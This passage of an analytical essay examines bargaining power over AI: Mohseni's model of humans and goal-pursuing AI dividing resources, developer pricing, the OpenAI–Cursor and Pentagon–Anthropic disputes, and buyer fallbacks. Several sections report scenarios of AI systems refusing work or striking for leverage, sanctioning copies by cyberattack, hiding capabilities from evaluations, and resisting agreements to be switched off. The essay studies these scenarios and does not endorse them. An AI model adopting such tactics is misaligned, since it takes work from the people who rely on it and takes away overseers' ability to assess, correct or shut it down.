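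Bayesian Investor's account of current systems suggests that the first row applies, but it dates from June 2026, and its claim about communication between copies could quickly become outdated. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, suggests that strikes at companies that employ AI workers could be an early form of collective action by AI systems. To keep a strike going, the systems would need a way to deal with copies that kept working, and Goldstein mentions cyberattacks as a possible sanction.

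Bayesian Investor considers help from people more feasible in the near term. An AI might persuade a few well-known bloggers to call for a boycott of its developer because an employee had lied to it. Customers would then hold the leverage and could decide whether the complaint deserved their support. Bayesian Investor expects that even one such boycott would lead companies to train later models to be more subservient, so a second attempt would be less likely to succeed.

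### What the AI needs from people

Mohseni's model covers AI systems that do pursue goals. It treats humans and AI as two parties that divide one unit of resources.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| κ | Capability, or what the AI produces per unit of resources at full productivity |
| θ | Independence, the fraction of that productivity the AI keeps without human support |
| x̄ | The smallest human share that sustains the labour and institutions the AI relies on |
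| s | The productivity of resources in human hands, which was 1 before AI |
| x_h | The share humans need to be as well off as before AI |
| δ | The fraction of their pre-AI payoff that humans lose if there is no deal |
| γ | The cost humans can impose on the AI if there is no deal, as a fraction of its maximum output |
| p | The AI's bargaining weight |

The human payoff from a share x of the resources is 1 − e^(−sx), where s is how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, humans had all the resources and s was 1, so their payoff was 1 − e^(−1), or 0.632. The share that would leave them equally well off with AI is x_h = 1/s. If AI makes resources four times as productive in human hands, then s = 4 and humans need only a quarter of the resources to match their earlier payoff.

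Without a deal, humans get 0.632 × (1 − δ) and the AI gets κ(θ − γ). The agreement is the weighted Nash bargaining solution, with p as the AI's weight.

#### The exchange condition

Suppose the AI places no value on human welfare and humans can't impose costs on it, so γ = 0. If humans get x, the AI produces κ(1 − x). Using all the resources alone, it would produce κθ. It therefore gains from a deal only if x is below 1 − θ, while humans are better off than before AI only if x is above x_h. A share below x̄ doesn't help the AI, because it would lose human support and give up resources as well. A deal that benefits both sides exists only if:

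θ < 1 − the larger of x̄ and x_h

If s = 4 and x̄, the share needed to sustain human work, is at most 0.25, exchange can keep humans above their baseline only if θ is below 0.75. If x̄ were 0.3, the limit would fall to 0.70. Capability, κ, doesn't affect the limit because it multiplies both what the AI earns with human help and what it earns alone. A more capable AI therefore depends no less on people unless θ also rises.

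The ability to impose losses on the AI gives humans a second source of leverage. With γ included, the AI would accept some deal that keeps humans above their baseline if x_h is less than 1 − θ + γ, again provided that x̄ is no larger than x_h. At θ = 0.9 and x_h = 0.25, γ must be above 0.15. But γ is relative to what the AI can produce. If humans can destroy a fifth of the AI's output today, and output grows tenfold while the damage they can do stays the same, γ falls from 0.2 to 0.02. Mohseni doesn't count a relationship as a mutualism if it rests only on this leverage, because the AI would do better without humans.

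#### When the AI has nearly all the bargaining power

The exchange condition shows only that a good deal is possible. As p approaches 1, the human payoff approaches the larger of what humans get without a deal and what they get from the share x̄. If δ = 0.5 and x̄ = 0.05, humans get 0.316 without a deal and 0.181 from the share, so their payoff approaches 0.316. That is half of what they had before AI, even if the AI can produce nothing without them.

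Mohseni tested the condition on 16,384 combinations of parameters. A deal that benefits both sides was possible in 62.3% of them, but the bargain produced such a deal in only 36.8%. The AI's bargaining power accounts for the difference. These percentages depend on the ranges Mohseni chose and aren't probabilities.

#### Solo output as an outside option

The model puts the AI's solo output in the disagreement point. This is appropriate if the AI can keep producing alone while talks continue. But if it produces nothing during a dispute, perhaps because people control its electricity, and could work alone only by leaving for good, its solo output is an outside option.

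The table compares the two treatments with s = 4, x̄ = 0.05, δ = 0.5 and γ = 0. It gives the human payoff as a percentage of the pre-AI baseline.

| θ | Disagreement payoff, p = 0.5 | Disagreement payoff, p = 0.8 | Outside option, p = 0.5 | Outside option, p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 119% | 90% | 126% | 97% |
| 0.5 | 103% | 77% | 126% | 97% |
| 0.7 | 84% | 65% | 111% | 97% |
| 0.9 | 51% | 50% | 52% | 52% |

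At equal weights, the AI can bargain for 60% of the resources without counting its solo output. An outside option of 50% is worth less than that, so it doesn't change the split, just as the hospital group's alternative worth 40 doesn't change the price. At θ = 0.7, the AI's threat to leave is credible, so humans must let it keep 70%. They get the remaining 30% and are still better off than before AI, whereas in Mohseni's version they are 16% worse off.

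The limit of 0.75 is the same in both versions, because the AI never accepts less than it could produce alone. The two versions differ most at moderate levels of independence. An analyst can choose between them by asking whether the AI could work without people for a month and then return to the talks.

#### Chokepoints

An AI's dependence on people doesn't help every group of people. If two or more identical groups can each supply an input the AI needs, they undercut each other until each gets only its disagreement payoff, which is below its baseline if δ is above zero. Mohseni concludes that leverage requires a chokepoint, such as a coalition that jointly controls the input.

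In one of Mohseni's examples, 5% of people control the AI's computing supply. They stay above their baseline until θ exceeds 0.92, even if the AI puts no weight on human welfare. At θ = 0.5, everyone else needs the AI to put a weight of 0.81 on human welfare to stay above theirs. The two groups differ because Mohseni assumes that the majority has less bargaining power and loses more from conflict.

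Conversely, if several AI systems compete to work with humans, the human share rises to as much as 1 − θ, at which point the winning system gains nothing from the partnership.

#### Two kinds of dependence

Mohseni's model mostly deals with what AI needs from humans, but the hospital group's problem is that it needs AI. That dependence enters the model mainly through δ. Mohseni has in mind losses from fighting, or from losing land, energy and materials to AI, but losing a fallback has the same effect in the formula. The hospital group earned 50 before adoption and would earn 20 in a stoppage, so its δ is 0.6.

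Everything above also assumes an AI that puts no weight on human welfare. For a fully independent AI (θ = 1), Mohseni calculates that this weight must exceed κx_h / (κx_h + 0.632) to keep humans above their baseline. With x_h = 0.25, the threshold is 0.80 at a capability (κ) of 10 and 0.98 at 100. These values depend on the units chosen for the two payoffs. They approach 1 only if the AI's use for extra resources keeps growing with its capability, an assumption that could be wrong.

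### What developers can charge today

For an organisation buying AI in 2026, the developer is usually the supplier with leverage. Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, model a monopolist that sells AI to many firms. It typically raises its fees until any further increase would make firms stop using AI. The firms can't make counteroffers, so the arrangement is closer to a price list than to a negotiation.

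If the monopolist charges only for use, and firms need the same skilled staff with or without AI, the most it can charge is the wages of the workers the AI replaces. If AI saves two hours of work on each unit of output, at $15 an hour, the limit is $30 per unit. But when most firms adopt AI, the displaced workers compete for other jobs and their wages fall. At $12 an hour the limit is $24, because a firm could drop AI and hire workers at the lower wage. The option to rehire workers protects buyers only while those workers keep their skills, and Athey and Scott Morton warn that a country that loses such capabilities may bargain from a weaker position. They also expect competing providers and open models to limit the monopolist's power.

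#### Switching between models

Buyers already have to change models regularly. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) describes OpenAI's plan to retire these models after six months' notice. A version of GPT-5 from August 2025 would stop working after 16 months. According to the tutorial, most programs only need the model's name changed, but some settings differ, and versions that customers have specially trained stop working on the same day.

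How much a forced change of model costs a buyer depends on which replacements the buyer can accept. Suppose an application reads 100 million tokens (the fragments of text by which developers charge) and writes 20 million each month. At the prices TecAdmin lists, GPT-5 mini costs $65 a month, the recommended replacement costs $200, and a cheaper new model costs $20. A buyer whose tests show that the cheaper model is good enough saves $45 a month, while one that needs the recommended replacement pays $135 more. Part of that increase pays for a more capable model, so not all of it reflects the supplier's leverage.

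These changes stay within one company. Moving to another developer can also require a new contract, a new security review and new connections to other software. But a buyer that has to change models anyway has probably kept the tests and staff for it, which makes leaving cheaper.

Buyers can also turn to open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for others to run. The coding platform Cursor built one of its models on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. UA.News' *Coding platform Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models*, citing CNBC, describes a US congressional report that attributes the spread of Chinese models to their cost, adaptability and near-leading performance. The report also finds no competitive American open model, and Cursor told the committees it would explore phasing out the Chinese ones. Political reasons may therefore prevent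 a buyer from using an open model that is otherwise good enough.

An open model's lag matters only to the extent that it reduces what the buyer earns. Suppose the best open model is six months behind, and the hospital group would earn 100 a year with the newest model and 94 with the open one, before paying for either. The developer can then charge at most the yearly cost of running the open model, plus 6, plus the yearly cost of switching. For a routine task such as bed assignment, the difference in earnings could be close to zero.

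#### OpenAI and Cursor

In August 2026, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor. Shah and Kalia reported for Reuters that SpaceX had agreed in June to buy Cursor's maker for $60 billion and had just completed the purchase. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) proposed a shutoff on November 12, the latest date its contract allowed, and ruled out supplying future models before then. OpenAI said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service, because other companies owned by Elon Musk had violated contracts.

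Cursor seemed to have good alternatives. Inzonex's *OpenAI cuts off Cursor after the SpaceX acquisition* reports that Cursor's chief executive put OpenAI's models at about 5% of user traffic. IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) adds that developers could still use supported OpenAI models in Cursor through their own accounts. If traffic is a fair measure of value and half of those users would have accepted another model, the loss would have been about 2.5% of Cursor's value to its users. But the chief executive had reason to give a low figure, and the estimate leaves out the loss of OpenAI's next model, Astra.

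The shutoff didn't happen. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*, citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI extended access on November 12 and announced a new agreement with SpaceX on December 2. By then Cursor had become Grok Build. Business Today's *OpenAI reverses course, keeps GPT 6 models on SpaceX owned Grok Build* confirms that Grok Build will offer OpenAI's GPT-6 models, including Astra, and that the agreement has stronger protections governing how SpaceX may use the models and their outputs. Neither company disclosed the financial terms.

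Without those terms, outsiders can't work out how the two sides divided the surplus. The new agreement suggests that both would have lost from a shutoff, and TechCrunch speculates that OpenAI wanted the revenue before selling shares to the public. But the agreement doesn't show that OpenAI was bluffing, because OpenAI had complained about compliance and the stronger protections may be the concession it wanted.

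#### Low, middle and high cases

The next table applies the earlier formulas to three versions of the hospital group. As before, the service is worth 100 and costs 10 to provide, and the two sides have equal bargaining weights. The figures are assumptions informed by the evidence above, in millions per year unless marked otherwise.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can do the work without AI | Staff, who already do it with AI advice | A reduced staff | Almost nobody |
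| Group's earnings in a stoppage | 60 | 20 | 10 |
| Best rival's value after its fee | 85 | 80 | 60 |
| Time to switch | 1 month | 4 months | 2 years |
| One-off cost of switching | 5 | 30 | 80 |
| Years compared | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Outside option | 81.5 | 63.3 | 24 |
| Price | 18.5 | 36.7 | 50 |
| Developer's share of the 90 that a deal yields | 9% | 30% | 44% |

In the low and middle cases, the rival sets the price, so a tougher or more patient developer would gain nothing. In the high case, the threat to leave has no effect when the two sides have equal bargaining weights, and a developer with a weight of 0.75 could charge 70. If split-the-difference describes real bargaining better, as some evidence from experiments and gas markets suggests, the three prices fall to about 14, 23 and 43.

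A company that connects to AI in a way that lets it switch models, as Cursor seems to, is close to the low case. The middle case fits an organisation that has rebuilt its daily work around one model but could adapt to another. The high case requires several unfavourable conditions at once, for example that only one developer has passed a security review and that the experienced staff have left.

#### A developer that relies on its own model

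An AI developer may use its own model to do research. Its rivals might not sell it a replacement, so without the model it would rely largely on what its staff can do unaided. If the model multiplies the pace of research by k, losing it cuts the pace by a fraction 1 − 1/k. If k is 1.5, the loss is one-third, and a three-month refusal sets the research back by one month of work at the current pace. Any speed-up below twofold means a loss of less than half.

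This limit holds only if the staff can still work as well as they did before they had AI. If skill loss and departures had reduced their unaided pace by 20%, a speed-up of 1.5 would imply a loss of 47%. The lost month could also matter more if a competitor was about to release a better model. And an average for all research may hide tasks that nobody can do without AI any longer, such as reviewing code that AI wrote faster than people could read it.

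### The entanglement argument

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that dependence on AI could grow until people can no longer reverse it. In their account, firms that rely on AI outpace those that don't, so the others have to adopt it too. Once AI sets the pace of business, managers need still more AI to keep up. People then lose the skills they would need to take over again, and essential services come to depend on automated processes. Eventually the AI systems, like a power grid, become too disruptive to switch off. This can happen without an AI demanding anything, because each step seems sensible to the people who take it.

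An organization can depend heavily on AI without depending heavily on any one AI system. Suppose the hospital group divides its work among three interchangeable AI services, so that losing one would cost it 5 a year and losing all three would cost it 80. Any one supplier can bargain only over the 5, however much the group needs AI in general.

The reply depends on the suppliers being independent, so it fails if the three services run on the same model and that model refuses, or if all the suppliers act together. It also doesn't help a government that wants to switch off every advanced system because of a safety problem. That government has no rival supplier to turn to, so the loss is the full 80. Hendrycks and colleagues are mostly concerned with this wider dependence.

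Competition among suppliers can increase buyers' overall dependence on AI. Low prices and easy switching encourage buyers to use AI for more tasks and to dismiss the people who used to do them. Each buyer is then well protected against its own supplier, but buyers as a group are less able to do without AI. An analyst should estimate separately what a buyer would lose without its current supplier and what all buyers would lose without AI, because one estimate is a poor guide to the other.

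Hendrycks and colleagues present the process as a scenario and don't measure how far it has gone. The argument also assumes that the skills disappear almost everywhere. Some buyers will keep staff who can do the work, either because the buyers doubt the technology or because the law requires it, and those staff could train others. Whether they could do so in time depends on how quickly essential services would fail.

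### When a deal is possible but doesn't happen

The price estimates assume that both sides know roughly what each can do and trust the agreement. Goldstein argues that both assumptions are especially doubtful between humans and AI. He is writing about war with AI systems that have roughly human-level power and goals that conflict with ours, which is very different from a dispute over a hospital contract, but both problems also arise in ordinary bargaining.

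He begins with two sides that can fight over a resource or divide it. Suppose fighting would destroy 20% of the resource and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each then expects 40% from a fight, so both prefer any division that gives each side between 40% and 60%. But if each believes it has a 70% chance of winning, each expects 56%. These add up to 112%, so no division satisfies both.

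Goldstein gives several reasons why beliefs about AI could diverge this much. Test scores can't be converted into a probability of winning a conflict, AI systems can behave unpredictably in new situations, and there is no record of earlier conflicts to learn from. Both sides may also bluff. Some people may assume that AI could never be more than a docile tool, and so see nothing to negotiate.

The same thing could happen over a refusal to work. Suppose the hospital's developer is sure it can replace a refusing model within a day, while the model acts on an estimate of two months. At 70 million a year, the loss is 0.2 million on the developer's estimate and 11.7 million on the model's, so an even split would be 0.1 million or 5.8 million. The two are unlikely to agree until the developer has tried to replace the model.

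Mohseni shows why testing the system beforehand might not help. Suppose people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable. If evaluations catch 40% of attempts to hide a capability, and being allowed to continue is worth 10 to the AI, hiding has an expected benefit of 6. The AI therefore does better by hiding whenever the burden of doing so is less than 6. As long as highly capable systems aren't too common, all of them hide their abilities, whether or not they share human goals. In this model, concealment is therefore not evidence of bad intentions, and the evaluations don't reveal how capable the AI is.

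The second problem is that a side whose power is growing can't easily promise to keep today's terms. Goldstein expects AI systems to become more capable, sometimes suddenly, so people may doubt that a bargain struck now will last. Some bargains also shift power. If an AI agrees to let people switch it off, it becomes weaker in every later dispute, so compromise on that point is especially hard.

Mohseni's version has two periods. Suppose people would get a payoff of 70 by halting AI development now and expect 50 if they let it continue, because the AI will need them less later. Both sides would prefer to continue if people got 75, but the AI will have no reason to keep a promise of 75 once it is stronger. People therefore halt development, which leaves both sides worse off than that deal would have. If the AI could bind itself in advance, people would halt only when no agreement could make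 both sides better off.

AI systems might become better than people at making such commitments. In *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, DiGiovanni imagines AIs that prove their commitments to each other, for example by opening their internal workings to inspection. One AI might commit to demanding everything if it can prove that the other would give in, and otherwise to accepting no less than half. Two AIs can still commit to incompatible demands and end up in conflict. The model also leaves out private information and commitments that aren't fully believable, so it can't show that inspection would solve the problems Goldstein describes between a company and its own AI.

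The AI would also have reason to doubt the company. Transformer notes that researchers often place models in invented situations without telling them, so a model has little reason to believe an offer is real. Three researchers have proposed that developers attach a credible "honest" tag to genuine offers and compensate models they have deceived in safety tests. The tag would work only if developers never used it in a test, and many current safety tests depend on the model not knowing what is real.

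## Improving the buyer's fallback

A buyer can improve what it would get without a deal, though it can do little about a supplier's patience or cash reserves. The hospital group could keep staff who know how to assign beds by hand, bring in a second supplier, or ask for a contract clause that keeps the service running during a dispute. All of these cost money, and some wouldn't lower the supplier's price.

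### What each measure is worth

As long as the group's alternative is too weak to affect the price, the group gets its inside option plus its share of the surplus. A deal yields 90 in total, so:

buyer's payoff = inside option + (1 − w) × (90 − inside option) = w × inside option + (1 − w) × 90

The group therefore gains w million from an extra million of inside option. As before, improving its outside option adds nothing until that option exceeds this payoff, after which each extra million adds a full million.

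If the group keeps enough trained staff for manual work to earn 50 a year instead of 20, its payoff at equal bargaining weights rises from 55 to 70. If manual work still earns 20, a second supplier that raises the group's outside option from 40 to 55 leaves the payoff at 55, but one that raises the option to 65 also lifts the payoff to 65.

If the present supplier has a weight of 0.75, the group starts with 40, because its alternative already sets the price. The trained staff then add 20 and the weaker second supplier adds 15. Both measures are worth more against a strong supplier, which would otherwise take most of the surplus.

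The table gives the yearly gain in millions, before the cost of the measure.

| Measure | What it changes | Gain at equal weights | Gain at a supplier weight of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retained skills | Inside option from 20 to 50 | 15 | 20 |
| Reserves that last six months | Inside option from 20 to 50, for six months | 0.7 | 3 |
| Supply at the old price of 30 until a new deal | Inside options from 20 and 0 to 70 and 20 | 15 | 30 |
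| The same clause, limited to six months | The same, for six months | 0.7 | 5 |
| Portable data | Outside option from 40 to 48 | 0 | 8 |
| Weaker second supplier | Outside option from 40 to 55 | 0 | 15 |
| Stronger second supplier | Outside option from 40 to 65 | 10 | 25 |
| Own system, built alone | Outside option from 40 to 45 | 0 | 5 |
| Own system, built with another group | Outside option from 40 to 65 | 10 | 25 |

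The zeros depend on the outside-option principle. If the parties split the difference instead, as the gas agreements suggest they sometimes do, the weaker second supplier would add 7.5 with equal bargaining weights.

### Reserves and continuity clauses

The group could pay an agency a retainer to keep pharmacists and clerks on call. If they would raise its manual earnings from 20 to 50 for six months, the group gains much less than it would from permanent skills, because the supplier knows when the cover ends and can wait. At a discount rate of 10%, the method used earlier for limited strike pay gives:

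(1 − e^(−0.1 × 0.5)) × 70 + e^(−0.1 × 0.5) × 55 = 55.7

At equal weights, the retainer is worth paying if it costs less than 0.7 million a year. At a supplier weight of 0.75, it is worth 3 million. The outside option sets the price in that case, and it rises to (25 + 270 − 80) / 5 = 43 because the extra staff would also cover the six months of a switch. The retainer may be worth even more against a supplier that would run out of cash within six months.

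A *continuity clause* keeps the service running at the old price until the parties sign a new contract. If the old price was 30, the price stays at 30, because a new contract would create no surplus.

The clause can also hurt the buyer. If the old price was 55, a clause that binds both sides would leave the group with 45 a year, 10 less than it would get from equal bargaining after a stoppage. The group should therefore ask for the right to end the arrangement itself. It also needs agreed quality standards and a court that would enforce the clause within days.

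Most clauses have a time limit, so they only postpone the increase. At equal weights, a six-month clause is worth 0.7 a year, a two-year clause 2.7 and a five-year clause 5.9. But a short clause can be worth more to a buyer that is ready to leave. The hospital group needs six months to switch, and if the old service runs until the move, its outside option rises from 40 to 45. At a supplier weight of 0.75, the group gains the full 5. A buyer should therefore ask for a clause at least as long as its switching time.

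The supplier will want something in return for the clause, usually a higher fee. The clause is likely to be cheapest before adoption, while several suppliers are still competing for the contract.

### Portable data, second suppliers and own production

Suppose the group keeps its data in an open format and regularly tests whether another system can read it. If this halves the one-off switching cost from 80 to 40, the outside option rises to (10 + 270 − 40) / 5 = 48. Even if the cost fell to zero, the outside option would be only 56, which would add 1 at equal weights.

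A copy of the data is far more valuable if the supplier could make a believable threat to delete the records. In the earlier example, such a threat left the group with 30. With its own up-to-date copy, the group would get 55 again. This gain of 25 a year requires some storage and a few days of testing.

A second supplier costs more because it has to pass a security review, connect to the group's systems and earn enough to stay interested. The benefit to the group depends on how soon that supplier could start work. If it could cover half the wards during a dispute and then hand them back, the inside option would rise to 40, the average of 60 on the covered wards and 20 on the rest. That adds 10 at equal weights. A framework contract with a rival that would need months to start improves only the outside option.

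Suppliers sometimes want their customers to have a second source. In 1988, the economists Joseph Farrell and Nancy Gallini argued that a monopolist can gain by inviting a competitor when customers must invest before they buy and fear high prices afterwards.

The hospital group would face this problem if it hadn't yet adopted the service and expected a supplier weight of 0.75. It would keep 40 after adopting, less than the 50 it already earns, so it would refuse, and the supplier would earn nothing. If the supplier licensed its technology to a rival, raising the group's outside option to 55, the group would adopt the service and pay 45, leaving the supplier a profit of 35. Licensing helps here because the supplier can't credibly promise a low price.

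The group could also build its own system. Suppose the system costs 200 to build and 15 a year to run. With the building cost spread over five years, and leaving aside building time, the system is worth 100 − 15 − 40 = 45 a year. At equal weights, that is too little to affect the price. If two groups of the same size share the building cost, the system is worth 65 a year to each, and each can credibly threaten to leave. Similarly, in Michael Katz's 1987 model, a chain of shops can get a lower price than a single shop by threatening to make the product itself, because it spreads the fixed cost over many shops.

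This gives buyers a reason to act together even when pooling their orders would gain them nothing, as when the supplier can serve every customer at the same cost. But they have to agree on one design, and each then depends on the other to pay its half.

### Paying for a fallback that the buyer never uses

In these models, the two sides usually settle immediately, so the group pays for trained staff who never have to replace the service. If the staff cost 12 a year but lower the price by 15, the group still gains 3. The supplier loses 15, so the two sides together are 12 worse off.

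Both would be better off if the group dismissed the staff in return for a price of 40. The group would then keep 60 instead of 58, and the supplier would earn 30 instead of 20. But once the staff have gone, the supplier can raise the price to 45, so a group that expects this will keep paying the staff.

The trained staff are also useful in an outage. If the service fails for one week a year, they save the group about 0.6 million (30 million / 52). Insurance against outages therefore justifies only a small part of the 12 million, and the rest is the cost of bargaining.

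Preparing to switch can be even more wasteful. At a supplier weight of 0.75, the group could spend the 80 on retraining and connections in the last six months of the old contract. The alternative would then be worth 60 a year with nothing more to pay, and the supplier would have to cut its price from 60 to 40. Over the remaining four and a half years, the group would save 90, which is 10 more than it spent. But it would stay with its old supplier throughout, so the 80 would only have improved its negotiating position.

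A buyer may also spend too little, because a rival that it helps to establish will lower prices for other hospitals, which paid nothing.

### Practice without AI

A buyer can preserve skills without the supplier's consent, but practice has a cost. Suppose staff do a fifth of the work by hand, and skilled manual work earns half as much as work with the service. The group's earnings fall from 100 to 90, so a deal yields 80 in total. With an inside option of 50, the group's payoff at equal weights is 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 80 = 65. That is 10 more than without practice, because the supplier bears half the cost through a lower price.

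Doing a fifth of tasks without AI may not be enough, though. In Park and colleagues' simulations, using the model of skill loss described earlier, requiring people to do 20% of tasks without AI preserved 92% more skill than the baseline. If the baseline left people with 30% of full competence, this practice would leave them with about 58%.

The paper's main equation also implies a simple test. When people do a fifth of the work themselves, their long-run skill is about:

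1 − 4 × (speed of forgetting / speed of learning)

Staff keep 80% of full competence if they forget at a twentieth of the speed they learn, but only 20% if they forget at a fifth of that speed. A buyer can't know these speeds in advance, so it should test staff every few months and give them more practice if their results get worse.

Practice has to include the task that the AI has taken over. Park and colleagues cite research on airline pilots who had relied on autopilots for years. The pilots kept their motor skills, but 38% failed basic tests of situational awareness. Nurses who only check suggested bed assignments may likewise forget how to assign beds themselves. The buyer could lose less by changing how the AI helps than by switching it off. In a student study that Park and colleagues also cite, unrestricted use of GPT-4 lowered later exam scores by 17%, while a version that gave hints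 instead of answers caused no decline.

The results of a scheduled day without the service can also support a customer's claim that it could manage alone, without a real stoppage.

### Governments and the option to restrain AI

Governments may want a fallback from AI development as a whole. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, should they come to think restraint necessary. One is society's dependence on AI. As the economy, the military and daily life rely more on it, the visible drawbacks of restraint grow. Barnett rates this dependence as difficult to reverse and thinks that it and the political influence of AI companies would make each other worse.

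He proposes banning very large training runs while letting people keep using existing systems. In bargaining terms, this works like a continuity clause. If the next model would raise the hospital group's earnings from 100 to 110, a ban on training would cost the group 10 a year, while switching off its present system would cost it 80.

The protection has limits. If developers had already trained a catastrophically dangerous model, governments would also have to monitor or restrict its use. Governments would also need a way to tell whether chips are training a new model or running an old one, and Barnett writes that the available methods have to advance beyond prototypes. If governments didn't trust the monitoring, they might have to switch the chips off, which would bring back the full cost. Investors who paid for data centres expecting better models would lose money in any case.

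Barnett assumes that the risks of continuing would probably outweigh these costs, and he doesn't estimate how dependent any country is. He argues for acting early mainly because it is uncertain when restraint will become impossible. The hospital example gives a similar reason to act early, since keeping trained staff costs a buyer much less than rebuilding a closed department.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

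In 2026, the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, set out to replace Anthropic, an AI supplier it had come to depend on. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives much of the history. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the department awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

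By February 2026, Claude was the only leading model on the military's classified networks. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported that it was the only model there, while Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic's AI tools* (2026) mentioned a second, less advanced one.

The department's leaders seem to have noticed their dependence late. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) describes an interview with Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations. After the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Anthropic asked the defence contractor Palantir whether the military had used Claude. Anthropic described the question as routine. Michael took it as a sign that the software might fail or refuse in the next operation, and realised that the department had no other supplier.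 Defense One reported that in late February the Pentagon was still asking its commands how much they used Claude.

#### How long a replacement would take

An official conceded in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) that the military would struggle to replace Claude quickly because rivals were "just behind" in specialised government uses. Defense One's sources said that getting an equally powerful tool back onto classified networks could take three months or longer, and that replacing the capability could take a year or more. A contractor's chief executive told Reuters, in a report carried by Air Force Times, that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months.

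These estimates measure different things. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that installing another model is simple. Staff then have to rebuild whatever they connected to the old one, get the result through security reviews, and learn where the new model makes mistakes. A bargaining estimate should count switching time until the replacement does useful work. If the hospital group needed 18 months instead of three, its outside option would fall from 42 to 32.

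The department signed agreements with rivals much faster than it could fully replace Claude. OpenAI announced an agreement for classified networks within hours of the break. Martin (2026) reports in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* that seven companies had signed by May 1, nine weeks after the order to stop using Claude. But Reuters found that some staff had gone back to searching large datasets with Microsoft Excel, and that others were delaying the change because they expected a settlement.

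Anthropic never cut the military off. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. When the talks failed, the department set a six-month period for removing Claude and said Anthropic would keep supplying it during that time. President Trump threatened legal consequences if the company didn't cooperate. The military continued to use Claude during the war with Iran. The case therefore doesn't show how much a sudden stoppage would have harmed the military.

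The hospital example left out one fallback, which is to keep using the current version during a dispute. The California court found it undisputed that Anthropic couldn't access, alter or shut down a model once the department had deployed it. A buyer in that position has an inside option close to the full value of the service, at least while it has a legal right to use the software, so the supplier's leverage comes mainly from the next version.

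#### A dispute about terms of use

In autumn 2025, the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law doesn't address. The department replied that the law should set the limits and that no supplier should have a veto over military decisions. Michael also feared that a model might stop working during a mission.

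Money could not easily settle this, because each side treated the two restrictions as a matter of principle, which is harder to adjust by degrees than a price. The two sides still had some room to negotiate, since they exchanged draft language for months, and on March 4 Michael wrote that they were "very close". But nobody can infer a bargaining weight from the result, because no surplus was divided in money.

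The department accepted months of disruption to avoid terms it disliked. Either it expected to lose less than outsiders thought, or it cared a great deal about the restrictions, and the public record doesn't show which. The new suppliers didn't give it everything it wanted either. According to Scientific American, OpenAI accepted the demand for full flexibility, then added limits on surveillance after a backlash from its staff and the public.

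#### Finding alternatives and punishing the supplier

Michael told his interviewer that he wanted several companies on the same terms because "I need redundancy". Signing contracts with them improved the department's fallback. The government also tried to worsen Anthropic's fallback, using the kind of threat that Nash's 1953 model describes.

On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said that if it didn't, he would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it. Amodei publicly refused. On February 27, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the label and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military.

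Under the price formula, the price falls by 10 × w if the hospital group raises its own inside option by 10, and by 10 × (1 − w) if it lowers the supplier's no-deal payoff by 10. At equal weights, either change cuts the price by 5. At a supplier weight of 0.75, and leaving aside the group's outside option, the cuts are 7.5 and 2.5. Lowering the supplier's payoff is therefore least useful against suppliers with high bargaining weight, which are the ones buyers most want to weaken. It also doesn't help the buyer if the service fails.

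Anthropic feared that the measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, many times what the agreement was worth, but it still refused. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns, and trade associations told the court that their members feared similar treatment. Suppliers with such fears may ask the government for higher prices or avoid working with it, which would weaken the government's fallback in later negotiations.

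#### The rulings

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on August 27, 2026 that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a fair process. Judge Rita Lin wrote that the department was free to choose its AI supplier but that the broader measures were illegal.

The department had also labelled Anthropic a risk under a second law, from 2018. A different court, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld that label on September 25 by two votes to one. In *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, Stanciuc (2026) reports the majority's reasoning that the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. The majority thought the department had acted over a contract term it considered essential, not over the company's support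 for regulation.

The judges said that the "supply chain risk" label depends on what a supplier does and requires no bad motive, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Under the ruling, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude and can bar contractors from using it in defence work, but Anthropic isn't excluded from the rest of the federal government.

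On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to the request, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

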